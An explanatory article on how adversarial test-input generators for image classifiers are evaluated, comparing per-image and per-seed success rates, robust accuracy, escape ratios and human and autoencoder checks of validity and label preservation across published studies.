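# How adversarial test-input generators for image classifiers are scored

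## What a test-input generator does and what its score should measure

A test-input generator is a program that produces new or altered images meant to make an image classifier err. Engineers use these programs to look for faults before a classifier goes into a car or a hospital. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) covers 89 studies from just one branch of the field, the earliest from 2017. Researchers compare generators using many different scores. They count how often the classifier errs, measure how far the new images lie from the originals, count the different errors, retrain the classifier to see whether it improves, or time the whole run. The same two generators can rank in opposite orders under different scores.

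### Classifiers, and the trouble with accuracy

An image classifier is a function from images to labels. A computer represents an image as a list of numbers, one per pixel and colour channel. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 greyscale handwritten digits, has 28 by 28 pixels and so 784 numbers. Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2024), in *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike*, write the classifier in two steps. First, a neural network turns the list into one probability for each class, and the probabilities sum to 1. Then the class with the highest probability becomes the label. For example, a picture of a "5" might get 0.90 for "5", 0.06 for "6" and the remainder spread over the other digits. If a change to the picture moves these probabilities to 0.47 for "5" and 0.49 for "6", the label changes to "6".

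The network consists of layers of small computing units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and passes it through a fixed function. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match the labels on a large set of images. Nothing in these calculations rejects an image that belongs to none of the classes the network was trained on. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) points out that an animal classifier returns the name of an animal even for a photograph of a car.

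The usual measure of a classifier is its accuracy, the share of images it labels correctly in a test set that developers kept out of training. This figure depends on the test set. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes new test sets for two standard photograph collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, built by closely following the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11% to 14% on ImageNet, so the original scores were a poor guide to how often a classifier would be wrong on new images. They were still a decent guide to which classifier was better, because the ranking barely changed.

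An average also does not show where the errors are. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, cut objects out of photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds. Li used half of a pool of 40 ImageNet classifiers to find the hardest way to pair eight kinds of object with eight kinds of background, which put airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea. Li then tested classifiers from the other half on new photographs and kept the 14 classifiers that pasting alone hardly affected. Their mean accuracy was 50.3% when the same objects and backgrounds were paired at random and 43.7% with the hardest pairing. Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026), in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, attribute such failures to shortcuts, where a classifier relies on a background, the lighting or an accompanying object that predicts the label well in the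 training set but badly elsewhere. In one of their examples, a classifier that detects glasses lost confidence, and sometimes gave the wrong answer, when they changed only the eyebrows or the sunlight.

Rare failures are even harder to find by sampling. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) calculate in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that if a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of showing a failure. The test labels are also imperfect. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) cites an estimate that about 20% of ImageNet images have more than one plausible label, so some "errors" are answers a person would accept.

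### One run, from seed to misclassified image

A generator searches for the failures that a fixed test set misses. It starts from seeds, which are labeled images that the classifier gets right, though some tools start from a position inside a generative model instead. *FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) explains that seeds must be classified correctly because an image the classifier already gets wrong is a failure without any help from a generator.

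The generator alters the seed, say by darkening it or adding fog or motion blur, and runs the classifier on the result. It then compares the predicted label with the expected label, which the testers assume is correct for the new image and is normally the seed's label. If the two differ, the generator outputs the image as misclassified. If they agree, it alters the image further or moves on to another seed, until it has used up its budget or met some target.

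Many generators use the classifier's probabilities to guide their alterations. If a change lowers the probability of "5" from 0.90 to 0.70, it went in a useful direction, even though the label is still "5". Some generators also have access to the inside of the network, which researchers call white-box access, and look for images that activate neurons no earlier test had activated. Black-box tools use only the classifier's outputs.

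### Pixels, latent vectors and outlines

Riccio and Tonella sort generators into three families by what each one alters, which has a large effect on how the images look.

The oldest tools in their comparison change pixels directly. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, take several classifiers built for the same task and a seed to which all of them give the same class *c*. The program picks one classifier, *j*, at random, and changes the image *x* so as to increase

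Σ(k≠j) F_k(x)[c] − λ · F_j(x)[c]

where F_k(x)[c] is the probability that classifier *k* gives to class *c*, and λ sets how much weight goes on pushing classifier *j* away from it. A further term rewards the activation of a neuron that has so far stayed inactive. Calculus yields the gradient, the direction in which to change each pixel for the fastest increase, and the program takes small steps along it until one classifier disagrees with the rest. Constraints keep the steps physically plausible. One allows only an equal change to every pixel, as if the light had changed; another confines the changes to a rectangle, like an obstacle in front of the lens.

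DLFuzz (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) needs only one classifier. It raises the probabilities of the runner-up classes (four by default) relative to that of the original class, and keeps the total change to the image small enough that people should not notice it.

SINVAD, the tool of Kang and colleagues, leaves the pixels alone and searches inside a generative model. The model is a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together on real images. An encoder E compresses an image into a shorter list of numbers, the latent vector, and a decoder rebuilds an image from it. For MNIST the vector has 400 entries. Because the decoder has learned from real digits, a slightly altered vector tends to come out as another plausible digit and seldom as static. Starting from a seed i₀, SINVAD adds random noise to its latent vector to make a population of candidates, decodes each one and queries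 the classifier. Every candidate image *i* gets a fitness value, with lower values better:

f(i) = ∞ if the label has not changed; otherwise f(i) = |E(i) − E(i₀)|

The program recombines and mutates the best candidates over many generations. The surviving image has a new label and a latent vector close to the seed's.

Most recent work is in this family. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) describes a field-wide shift towards generative models and uses a diffusion model, which builds an image by removing noise step by step. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco, 2026) uses generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to make images that a second network cannot tell from real ones.

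DeepJanus generates images by changing a description of the object. Riccio and Tonella (2020), in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, trace each MNIST digit into an outline of smooth curves, move one of the points that define a curve, and draw the outline back into 28 by 28 pixels. The strokes stay smooth, so the result still resembles handwriting. DeepJanus searches for pairs of similar images that the classifier treats differently. For each image, it subtracts the highest probability of any other label from the probability of the expected label, so the result is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong. The product of the two results is negative exactly when the images lie on opposite sides of the border between correct and incorrect classification. The method requires a good model of the object. Riccio and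 Tonella found none for complex photographs, so they left DeepJanus out of the ImageNet trials in their 2022 comparison.

### The oracle problem

In software testing, an oracle is any mechanism that decides whether an output is correct. Many systems have no oracle that is easy to apply, so the only way to check an answer is to redo the work by hand or use some other laborious judgment. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) gives this as the standard meaning of the oracle problem. Test-input generators for image classifiers have this problem too. A person labelled the seed image, but nobody has labelled the altered one, so the generator reuses the seed's label, assuming the alteration was too slight to matter. If the alteration turned a "5" into a "6", a classifier that answers "6" is right, but the generator records a failure. The altered image may also no longer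 be a digit at all.

Comparing classifiers, as DeepXplore does, avoids the assumption. When two classifiers disagree about an image that has one right answer, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement does not show which, and the comparison misses errors that all the classifiers share. In *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026) test their generator both ways, comparing the classifier's answer on the generated image with its answer on the seed and with a second classifier's answer. They treat a changed prediction as a sign of instability and not as a proven error, which seems right. Chen and colleagues choose the oracle according to the feature being changed. A change to an irrelevant feature, such as the eyebrows in the glasses task, should barely affect the classifier's output, and they count a large shift as a fault even if the predicted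 label stays the same.

The assumption that a generated image keeps its seed's label is safer for some tools and classifiers than for others. Guo and colleagues looked through all 366 images that DLFuzz had produced in their trials and found none that had changed identity, though they were judging their own tool. Riccio and Tonella gave DeepJanus images to 20 outside assessors. With a poorly trained classifier (84.34% accuracy), the assessors recognised the seed's digit in 82 of 90 misclassified images. With a good one (99.11%), the number fell to 69. The generator has to change an image more to make a better classifier err, so more of the images lose their label.

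The human study of SINVAD points to the same difficulty. Kang and colleagues asked 300 people how strongly images resembled each of two classes, and SINVAD's images confused them more than images from two well-known pixel attacks did. Kang and colleagues take this as evidence that the search stays among realistic images. It may well be, but if people find it hard to tell whether an image shows a "7" or a "9", its expected label is also in doubt.

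### Three purposes

Carlini and colleagues argue that the reason for evaluating a defence against attacks should determine the evaluation method. The same applies to generators, which people use for at least three purposes.

Testing whether a classifier can resist an attacker requires a description of the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted changes, called a threat model. Often the permitted changes are those below a fixed distance from the original image. Within that limit, one successful adversarial image per seed is enough, and more from the same seed add little. The image doesn't have to be one a camera would ever record. Riccio and Tonella consider pixel tools more relevant to this kind of security testing than to testing whether a system works in ordinary use.

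An engineer who worries about fog or untidy handwriting needs nearly the opposite. Kang and colleagues say testing should find realistic situations in which the system fails, and they doubt that carefully crafted noise would ever occur in practice. A tight limit on distance from the original image can rule out such situations, since fog changes almost every pixel, so Vekariya and colleagues omit these limits. For this engineer, the score should measure whether people still recognise the object and how many different situations the failures cover, because many failing images may show the same fault.

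The images can also serve as training data. Pei and colleagues retrained classifiers on DeepXplore's output and gained up to 3% in accuracy over retraining on the same number of random or adversarial images. In this use, a wrong expected label directly harms the classifier, which learns from it. The number of failures found matters only indirectly, and the natural test is how well the classifier performs after retraining, on images chosen to represent those it will encounter in use.

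### Two invented generators

Suppose two generators, A and B, test the same classifier of handwritten digits. Both start from the same 100 seed images, drawn from all ten classes, and make ten images from each. People then look at every misclassified image and call it valid if they can confidently read it as some digit, and label-preserving if that digit matches the seed's.

| | Generator A | Generator B |
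|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Misclassified images | 300 | 120 |
| Seeds behind them | 30, with all ten images each | 80: 40 with one image, 40 with two |
| Wrong labels from the classifier | "8" every time | all ten digits, 12 images each |
| Valid images among the misclassified | 300 | 90 |
| Valid and label-preserving | 270, from 27 seeds | 45, from 45 seeds |
| Running time | 1 hour | 3 hours |

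When one of B's seeds produces two misclassified images, the classifier gives them different wrong labels. The 30 images from A that no longer match their original label all come from three seeds, and people read each of them as another digit. Of the 75 such images from B, people read 45 as another digit and cannot confidently read the other 30 as any digit.

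## Success rates and error rates

Most evaluations of a generator start by counting misclassified images. Researchers then divide the count by the number of images, the number of seeds or another quantity to get a score, and the choice of divisor can reverse the ranking of two generators.

### Four scores from one run

The per-image success rate is the share of generated images that the classifier misclassifies. Many papers call it the attack success rate, a name from security research. The per-seed success rate is the share of attempted seeds that yield at least one misclassified image. Papers often call it the defect detection rate, and Duan and colleagues call it seed coverage. The raw count is the number of misclassified images a generator produces within a fixed budget, such as 10,000 images or an hour of computing.

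The error rate is one minus the classifier's accuracy on a set of generated images. When the set contains everything the generator made, the error rate equals the per-image success rate. But some tools keep only the images that fooled the classifier, and on such a set the error rate is close to 100% however many attempts the tool made. Vekariya and colleagues used a fuzzer, a program that makes many random alterations and keeps the useful ones. Their classifiers averaged 2.82% accuracy on the images it kept. The resulting error rate of 97.18% follows from how the fuzzer selected images and doesn't show how often its alterations succeeded.

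For the two invented generators, the scores come out as follows.

| | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw count of misclassified images | 300 | 120 |
| Per-image success rate | 300 / 1,000 = 30% | 120 / 1,000 = 12% |
| Per-seed success rate | 30 / 100 = 30% | 80 / 100 = 80% |
| Error rate on all generated images | 30% | 12% |
| Error rate on the misclassified images alone | 100% | 100% |

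A scores much higher per image, and B scores much higher per seed. The per-image rate is more useful to a tester who pays for every image and wants few wasted, while the per-seed rate is more useful to one who wants to know how many ordinary images have a failure near them.

The two rates constrain each other. Suppose a generator makes *k* images from every seed. A successful seed accounts for at least one misclassified image and at most *k*, so

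per-image rate ≤ per-seed rate ≤ *k* × per-image rate

With *k* = 1 the rates must be equal. They can also be equal with a larger *k* if every seed either always fails or never fails, as with A.

Papers calculate attack success differently, so the formula is a more reliable guide than the name. *Almost for Free* (2026), which uses simple image filters to fool classifiers, defines it as the share of images whose predicted label changes, whether or not the original prediction was correct. *SAIPAS* (2025), which studies classifiers of radar images, defines it as the share of correctly classified images that become misclassified after the attack. It uses "fooling rate" and "attack success rate" interchangeably for this quantity, which it traces to a 2015 work that called it the error rate.

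Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 images correctly, and an attack makes 48 of those 80 labels wrong. The attack also changes the labels of ten of the other 20 images, and four of those ten become correct. The formula in *Almost for Free* divides the 58 changed labels by all 100 images, which gives 58%. The formula in *SAIPAS* divides the 48 new errors by the 80 images that were originally labeled correctly, which gives 60%. The error rate on the altered images is 64%, because it counts the 48 new errors and the 16 images that were wrong before the attack and are still wrong.

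### Robust accuracy

Security researchers often report robust accuracy instead. This is the share of all test images that the classifier still labels correctly after the worst change within a fixed limit, such as a change of at most 0.025 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Nobody can try every permitted change, so researchers run an attack and count the images that the classifier still labels correctly.

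The per-seed success rate converts into this figure if the seeds are a random sample of the test images the classifier gets right and every generated image stays within the limit:

measured robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − per-seed success rate)

Suppose the classifier in the invented example has a clean accuracy of 98%, and both generators respect the same limit. Its accuracy under attack is then 0.98 × 0.70 = 68.6% with A and 0.98 × 0.20 = 19.6% with B. A single failure within the limit is enough to count a seed as broken, so a weak generator, which finds fewer failures, makes a classifier look more robust than it is. If the altered images still show their original digits, 19.6% is therefore closer to the classifier's true accuracy under attack.

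The per-image rate cannot be converted this way unless the generator makes one image per seed. Putting B's 12% into the formula would give a falsely reassuring 86.2%. Converting the raw count requires at least the number of seeds. The error rate equals one minus robust accuracy only when the set contains only the worst image the attack could find for each test image, including the test images the classifier misclassified before the attack. Many generators have no fixed limit, so their success rates have no counterpart in robust accuracy.

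### Four generators on three datasets

*Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2025) measured both success rates for four tools. DeepHunter is a fuzzer that alters brightness, pixels and geometry, guided by how many of the network's internal states its images reach. DeepFault finds neurons whose activity is associated with wrong answers and changes pixels to activate them. AdvGAN trains a network that outputs a misleading perturbation for an image in a single pass. SINVAD searches the latent space of a variational autoencoder.

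The study used classifiers of increasing size, pairing MNIST with LeNet-5, CIFAR-10 with VGG16 and ImageNet with EfficientNetB3. Ten separate groups of 100 images were drawn from each test set, all correctly classified by the paired model, and every tool was run on every group with its default parameters. The number of generated images varied from tool to tool. For tools with several modes (six for DeepHunter, three for DeepFault), the study averaged the results across modes.

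| Per-seed / per-image success rate | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepHunter | 71.4% / 38.24% | 72.04% / 5.97% | 34.0% / 2.27% |
| DeepFault | 1.0% / 1.0% | 90.0% / 90.0% | 42.6% / 42.6% |
| AdvGAN | 99.1% / 99.1% | 83.8% / 83.8% | 32.0% / 32.0% |
| SINVAD | 89.0% / 89.0% | 52.3% / 80.2% | 100% / 100% |

DeepHunter's two scores on CIFAR-10 differ by a factor of twelve because of how it works. According to *DeepHunter* (2018), the program picks a batch of seeds, assigns each a number of mutations, discards the mutants that look meaningless and passes the rest to the classifier together. It keeps a batch for further mutation if the batch puts the classifier into new internal states, even if none of its images fooled the classifier. So most mutants are mild alterations that the classifier handles well, but a seed counts as a success if the classifier gets even one of its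 many mutants wrong.

Only 5.97% of DeepHunter's images failed, but 72.04% of the seeds had at least one failure, so by the inequality above it must have made at least twelve images per seed on average. If every image had the same independent chance of failing, it would have needed about 21 per seed. The real number is probably higher, because some seeds are easier to break than others and failures cluster on them.

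AdvGAN makes one image per seed, so its per-image and per-seed scores must be equal, and DeepFault's two scores also match. Mzoughi and colleagues take DeepHunter's low per-image score as a sign that its alterations work less well on more complex images. That may be part of the reason, but its per-seed score barely changed between MNIST and CIFAR-10, and making more mutants per seed could cause the same drop in the per-image score.

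Generators rank differently depending on whether success is measured per seed or per image. On CIFAR-10, DeepHunter has a higher rate than SINVAD per seed but a much lower one per image. On ImageNet, it is two points ahead of AdvGAN per seed and almost 30 points behind per image. The two-point lead could be due to chance, since the sampling error on such a difference with 1,000 seeds is also about two points. Per-image rates are less certain than they would be if the images were independent, because images from one seed tend to fail together. In the invented example, A's 300 failures are closer to 30 independent observations.

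SINVAD's per-image rate on CIFAR-10 (80%) is higher than its per-seed rate (52.3%), which is impossible if every seed yields the same number of images. The study's explanation is that SINVAD focuses more on adversarial examples than on detecting defects, but this doesn't account for the higher per-image rate. SINVAD may have returned an image for only about 65 of every 100 seeds. The 52.3 failures per 100 seeds would then come from 65 images, a rate of 80%, while the seeds without an image would still count in the per-seed rate.

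### A perfect score from black images

SINVAD's 100% success rate on ImageNet is the highest in the comparison, but it is also the least useful because the method produced invalid images, some of them plain black. Mzoughi and colleagues could not adapt its autoencoder to ImageNet's larger and more varied photographs. The classifier's label for a black image almost never matches the seed's label, so nearly every black image counts as a success. The study reports that these images are invalid, but the success rate alone does not show this.

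A tool that ignored the seed and always output the same picture would provide a baseline for these scores. The classifier would give that picture the same label every time. If the seeds were spread evenly over *K* classes, that label would be wrong for all but 1/*K* of them, so the tool would score 1 − 1/*K* on both rates. That is 99.9% on ImageNet and 90% on MNIST or CIFAR-10.

On MNIST, a blank square would score slightly higher than the 89.0% SINVAD actually achieved. DeepFault's 90.0% on CIFAR-10 is exactly the success rate that would result if the classifier gave every input the same label. This may well be a coincidence, but checking would require a list of the labels the classifier gave, not just the success rate.

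### A hidden denominator

Reported figures sometimes don't match their written definitions. Merabishvili and colleagues study truncation, a setting that pulls a generative model's latent vectors towards their average, making the images more typical but less varied. They define fault detection as the proportion of human-validated images that the classifier gets wrong. For MNIST without truncation, they report 504 sampled seeds, 11 validated images and a fault rate of 2.18%, which is the number of validated images divided by the number of seeds. A reader relying on the definition would wrongly conclude that the classifier handled almost 98% of the valid images correctly.

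The classifier misclassified all 11 validated images. Both of the paper's search methods record an image only after its predicted label has changed, so under the stated definition the fault rate would be 100% in every row. The published figure is instead 11 / 504, the number of validated images divided by the number of seeds sampled. The same division reproduces all 24 fault rates the paper reports across three datasets, except that a few are truncated instead of rounded. The human-validated rate in the neighbouring column is 44%, or 11 out of 25, because the target for each run was 25 images with a changed label.

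The score they calculated is sensible. It is a per-seed success rate that counts a success only if people accept the image, and it shows how many seeds a tester must use per usable failure. The confusion still matters when comparing settings.

| MNIST setting | Seeds | Validated, of 25 | Validated per seed | Fault rate as defined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 504 | 11 (44%) | 2.18% | 100% |
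| Fixed truncation at 0.6 | 455 | 20 (80%) | 4.39% | 100% |
| Truncation adapted to each seed | 161 | 15 (60%) | 9.31% | 100% |

Fixed truncation produces the largest share of acceptable images, but adaptive truncation produces twice as many acceptable images per seed. The paper also reports 42 seeds per validated image without truncation, but dividing 504 seeds by 11 validated images gives 45.8. Readers comparing such rates across papers should first recalculate them from the raw counts, which is impossible if a paper omits the counts.

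Raw counts can have the same problem. Duan and colleagues report 2,982 failures for their generator, LATTE, on one MNIST classifier with 100 seeds, but they give the budget in a single sentence as both 10,000 images per seed and 10,000 images in total. The share of images that fooled the classifier is about 30% if the total was 10,000 and about 0.3% if each seed had 10,000. Their timings are for 10,000 images, which suggests the smaller total. For a second MNIST classifier, they report 2,875 failures in the main comparison and over 4,300 in a later experiment at LATTE's default setting, so something else may have differed between the two.

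### Dropped seeds, early stops and ceilings

Even when the denominator is clear, a success rate leaves out the classifier's ordinary errors, because the seeds are images it already classifies correctly. Vekariya and colleagues dropped 2,600 of the 10,000 test images for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, because their classifier was only 74% accurate. On MNIST they dropped about 140. If two classifiers with these accuracies both had a per-seed success rate of 50%, the more accurate one would still get about 49% of all test images right after the attack, and the other would get 37%. The weaker classifier is also tested without the images that are hardest for it, which makes it look more robust than it is.

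Many searches stop at the first failure, so the raw count of failures cannot exceed the number of seeds, and the per-image rate depends on whether discarded candidates count as generated images. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* compares a new diffusion-based tool, HyNeA, with two others and stops each search once the classifier errs. HyNeA and one of the other tools, GIFTbench, both reach a misclassification rate of 100% on ImageNet. On one of the three classifiers, HyNeA made about 25 queries per image and GIFTbench about 700. The misclassification rate does not reflect this difference because it counts only the final image.

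Given enough attempts per seed, good tools find a failure for nearly every seed. In the comparison by Duan and colleagues, LATTE found one for every seed on all six classifiers. Mimicry, which blends the latent vectors of two images, did so for 98% to 99% of seeds, and SINVAD for 29% to 44%. The researchers note that the per-seed rate "quickly saturates" at this number of attempts, and use it only to check that the failures do not all come from a few seeds. The top two tools still differ in their raw counts, with LATTE finding 2,982 failures on the first MNIST classifier and Mimicry 2,451.

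A small budget per seed lowers the success rate. Vekariya and colleagues ran their fuzzer for 15,000 iterations on 24,166 seeds from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. If each iteration picks one seed, the fuzzer can reach at most 62% of them. Their two best strategies produced failures from 48.82% and 48.10% of the seeds. They suspect that many SVHN seeds never trigger new internal states, but having too few iterations could explain much of the shortfall.

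Success rates also rise when an attack is allowed to change the image more. *FARE* (2026) describes a detector that decides whether an image came from a certified image generator, and tests it with an attack that tries to get other images accepted. The attack may change each pixel by at most 0.025 and must keep the image within a maximum LPIPS distance, a score computed by a neural network to approximate how different two pictures look to people. On one dataset, the success rate rose steeply as the researchers relaxed the LPIPS limit.

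| Maximum LPIPS distance | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05% |
| 0.05 | 0.67% |
| 0.1 | 5.53% |
| 0.25 | 23.86% |
| 0.5 | 58.10% |
| No limit | 77.64% |

The attack and the detector are the same in every row, but the success rate depends on how much change is permitted, so the rate is hard to interpret unless that limit is reported with it. Duan and colleagues found a milder effect with LATTE. Moving further from the seed in latent space produced more failures at first, but the count levelled off after three or four of the five steps tested, while the images kept moving further from their seeds.

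Success rates also count repeats of one weakness as separate discoveries. All 300 of A's failures have the wrong label "8" and may come from a single fault. The per-seed rate reduces this problem because it counts each seed once. Vekariya and colleagues report it as seed queue utilisation, the share of available seeds that led to at least one misclassified image. It averaged 6.99% when they chose seeds by the method of TensorFuzz, an early fuzzer, and 64.61% when they used DeepHunter's method.

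The reason is how each method picks the next image to mutate. TensorFuzz picks from a pool of six images, five of which are the most recent additions to its queue, so it keeps returning to descendants of the same few seeds. DeepHunter becomes less likely to pick an image the more often it has mutated that image. Vekariya and colleagues' own method allows at most 100 mutations per original seed and reached a per-seed rate of 77.58%. But a high per-seed rate doesn't prove that a method finds varied faults, because one fault, such as poor handling of dark images, can cause errors for every seed in the set.

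### Targeted success and the escape ratio

The rates so far count any wrong label, but targeted success counts only one that the tester chooses in advance. It is the share of generated images to which the classifier gives that label, leaving out seeds that already have it. If the target is "8", ten of the 100 seeds in the invented example drop out, because the seeds cover all ten digits evenly. A then scores 300 / 900, or 33%, and B scores 12 / 900, or 1.3%. For any other target, A scores zero. The measure is useful when some confusions matter more than others, such as mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit sign. It also shows whether a tool can aim for a particular error or only finds whichever comes first.

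The escape ratio is a related measure of control. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* defines it, for classifiers with many classes, as the share of generated images whose new label is not among the two classes that the classifier ranked highest for the original image. A lower ratio is better. For example, if a classifier ranks "hen" first and "cock" second for the original image, a generated image that it labels "pizza" counts as an escape, but one that it labels "cock" does not.

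An image that keeps its original label cannot escape, so subtracting the escape ratio from the misclassification rate leaves the share of images that reached the runner-up class. In effect this is a targeted success rate with the runner-up as the target. For one of the study's three ImageNet classifiers, a WideResNet-50, the figures are:

| | Misclassified | Escaped | Reached the runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|
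| HyNeA | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| GIFTbench | 100% | 84% | 16% |
| Mimicry | 82% | 52% | 30% |

HyNeA and GIFTbench have equal plain success rates but differ widely in how well they control which wrong class the classifier predicts. The comparison is somewhat lopsided because HyNeA optimises each image towards a chosen class, while GIFTbench recombines latent vectors and adds noise to them until the classifier errs. GIFTbench's high escape ratio shows that the errors it causes fall in unexpected classes, which a tester looking for surprises might prefer.

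A low escape ratio is hard to interpret without the success rate, because a tool that changes nothing gets the best possible score, zero. On CelebA, a set of face photographs labelled with attributes such as glasses or a smile, the escape ratio measures how often attributes other than the targeted one change. Mimicry had the lowest ratio, 0.01, but changed the targeted attribute in only 1% of its images. HyNeA had a ratio of 0.11 and changed the targeted attribute in every image.

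The name also refers to two different formulas. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (2024) introduced both Mimicry and the measure, and under its formula a new image escapes if its two highest-ranked classes do not include the original class. The 2026 paper describes its multi-class formula as identical, but under that formula a new image escapes if its label is not one of the original image's two highest-ranked classes. Suppose the classifier ranks "5" first and "6" second for the original image. A new image ranked "8" first and "5" second escapes only under the 2026 formula, and one ranked "6" first and "8" second escapes only under the 2024 formula.

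The older formula suits its purpose of scoring searches for images on the border between the original class and another. By that formula, Mimicry scored 0.07 on ImageNet and SINVAD scored 0.59. Mimicry's score of 0.52 in the later study doesn't show that the tool got worse, because that study used a different formula and replaced the objectives that guide Mimicry's search with HyNeA's.

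## Validity and label preservation

A misclassified image is only a candidate failure until someone checks whether it still shows something the task covers and whether it still belongs to the same class as the seed image.

### A "5" that becomes a "6"

Riccio and Tonella call an input valid if a person who knows the domain can confidently give it one of the task's labels. If a generator bends the lower stroke of a "5" until it closes into a clear "6", the image is valid but does not preserve the seed's label.

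Realism is a separate matter. Riccio and Tonella's example is a digitally altered dog that people still recognise as an animal even though it looks extremely unrealistic. Three images made from the same "5" show how the properties come apart:

| Altered image | Valid | Label-preserving | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A "5" on a speckled background that no pen and paper would produce | yes | yes | no |
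| A clear "6" in ordinary handwriting | yes | no | yes |
| A plain black square | no | no | no |

Researchers often fail to distinguish these properties. In their survey of coverage-guided testing, Guo and colleagues list average pixel distance, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) and manual inspection as ways to assess validity. FID compares a whole set of generated images with a set of real ones, using statistics of the features a neural network extracts from them. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* reports that FID closely followed people's ratings of realism when the researchers varied one setting of their generator, with a rank correlation of 0.82. This supports using FID as a stand-in for realism, but the calculation uses no labels, so a batch of clear sixes made from fives could also get a good FID.

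### From misclassified images to true failures

The number of true failures is a product of three quantities:

true failures = misclassified images × share valid × share of the valid images that preserve the label

For the invented generators, this gives 300 × 100% × 90% = 270 images for A and 120 × 75% × 50% = 45 for B. After the check, A has 6 times as many images as B, up from 2.5 times. B still leads in seeds, but by 45 to 27 instead of 80 to 30.

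The formula misses one kind of genuine error. If the "5" has become a clear "6" and the classifier answers "8", the classifier is wrong, but the formula excludes the image because its label changed. Testers can catch such errors by asking people what they see and comparing their answers with the classifier's.

### Five generators and 220 assessors

Riccio and Tonella's 2022 comparison was the first large study in which people checked both validity and label preservation. It covered DeepXplore, DLFuzz, SINVAD, DeepJanus and Feature Perturbations, which alters the output of a generative model's early layers. Each tool produced 100 misclassified images for MNIST and 100 for SVHN, always starting from an image of a "5". All but DeepJanus also produced 20 for ImageNet, starting from an image of a pizza.

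The 220 assessors came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Two people classified each image as one of the ten digits or as "not a digit". For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, they chose between pizza, the classifier's answer, another real-world object and no real-world object. Every survey contained one image with an obvious answer. Riccio and Tonella accepted only people who got it right, and discarded images on which the two assessors disagreed.

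On MNIST, people judged 96% of the images valid on average. Of the valid images, 99% of DLFuzz's kept their label, but only 58% of SINVAD's and 54% of Feature Perturbations' did. SVHN was much harder. The table gives the results for each tool's 100 misclassified SVHN images, with the last column calculated from the published percentages. DAIV and SelfOracle are automated validators meant to replace the human assessors.

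| SVHN | Accepted by DAIV | Accepted by SelfOracle | Assessors agreed | Valid, according to both | True failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 51 | 99 | 68 | 52 (77%) | 41 |
| DLFuzz | 100 | 100 | 73 | 70 (96%) | 35 |
| Feature Perturbations | 99 | 100 | 75 | 61 (81%) | 28 |
| SINVAD | 100 | 100 | 74 | 67 (90%) | 6 |
| DeepJanus | 0 | 1 | 76 | 46 (61%) | 4 |

SINVAD ranked second on validity but second to last on true failures. Its images looked like house numbers, but only 9% of the valid ones still showed a "5". Riccio and Tonella think SINVAD strays too far in the latent space because, unlike Feature Perturbations, it does not keep the generative model's internal values within the range seen in training. DeepXplore produced the most true failures, although its images were harder to recognise, partly because its lighting change turned some almost completely white or black.

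All the digit seeds were fives, which limits how far these figures generalise. A "5" needs only a small change to become a "6", and a digit that resembles fewer others might keep its label more often.

### Autoencoders as validators

DAIV and SelfOracle both use a variational autoencoder trained on the same images as the classifier. The autoencoder can accurately reconstruct images similar to its training data but not unfamiliar ones, so a poor reconstruction suggests an invalid image. The two validators use different criteria for a poor reconstruction.

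SelfOracle, which its developers first proposed for self-driving systems, needs only the training images. It measures the reconstruction error on each of them and fits a Gamma distribution, a skewed curve with a long right tail, to the results. The tester chooses an acceptable rate of false alarms, and the threshold *t* is the point that satisfies

P(reconstruction error > *t*) = false alarm rate

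Riccio and Tonella used a rate of 0.01%, so SelfOracle should reject about one ordinary image in 10,000.

DAIV, short for Distribution-Aware Input Validation, also needs a set of images that are clearly outside the task. Its autoencoder returns a mean and a spread for every pixel, and its score, reconstruction fidelity, falls when the rebuilt image is inaccurate or uncertain. To separate outside images from ordinary ones, DAIV scores both sets, tries many thresholds and keeps the one with the highest F-measure, which combines the share of accepted images that are ordinary with the share of ordinary images that are accepted. In the 2022 study, the outside images were pictures of clothing for MNIST, CIFAR-10 images for SVHN and celebrity faces for ImageNet.

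Neither validator uses the seed or its label in its calculation. A clear "6" resembles the training images as much as a clear "5" does, so both validators accept it even if the seed was a "5". Both accepted all 100 of SINVAD's SVHN images.

SelfOracle and DAIV also reject legible images in an unfamiliar style. DeepJanus redraws house numbers as black-and-white outlines. Where people agreed on whether these images were legible, they could read 61% of them. SelfOracle accepted one of the 100 images and DAIV accepted none. On ImageNet, both accepted every image, including four from SINVAD in which neither assessor saw a real-world object. Riccio and Tonella explain that an autoencoder trained on such varied photographs learns enough small visual features to rebuild almost any picture.

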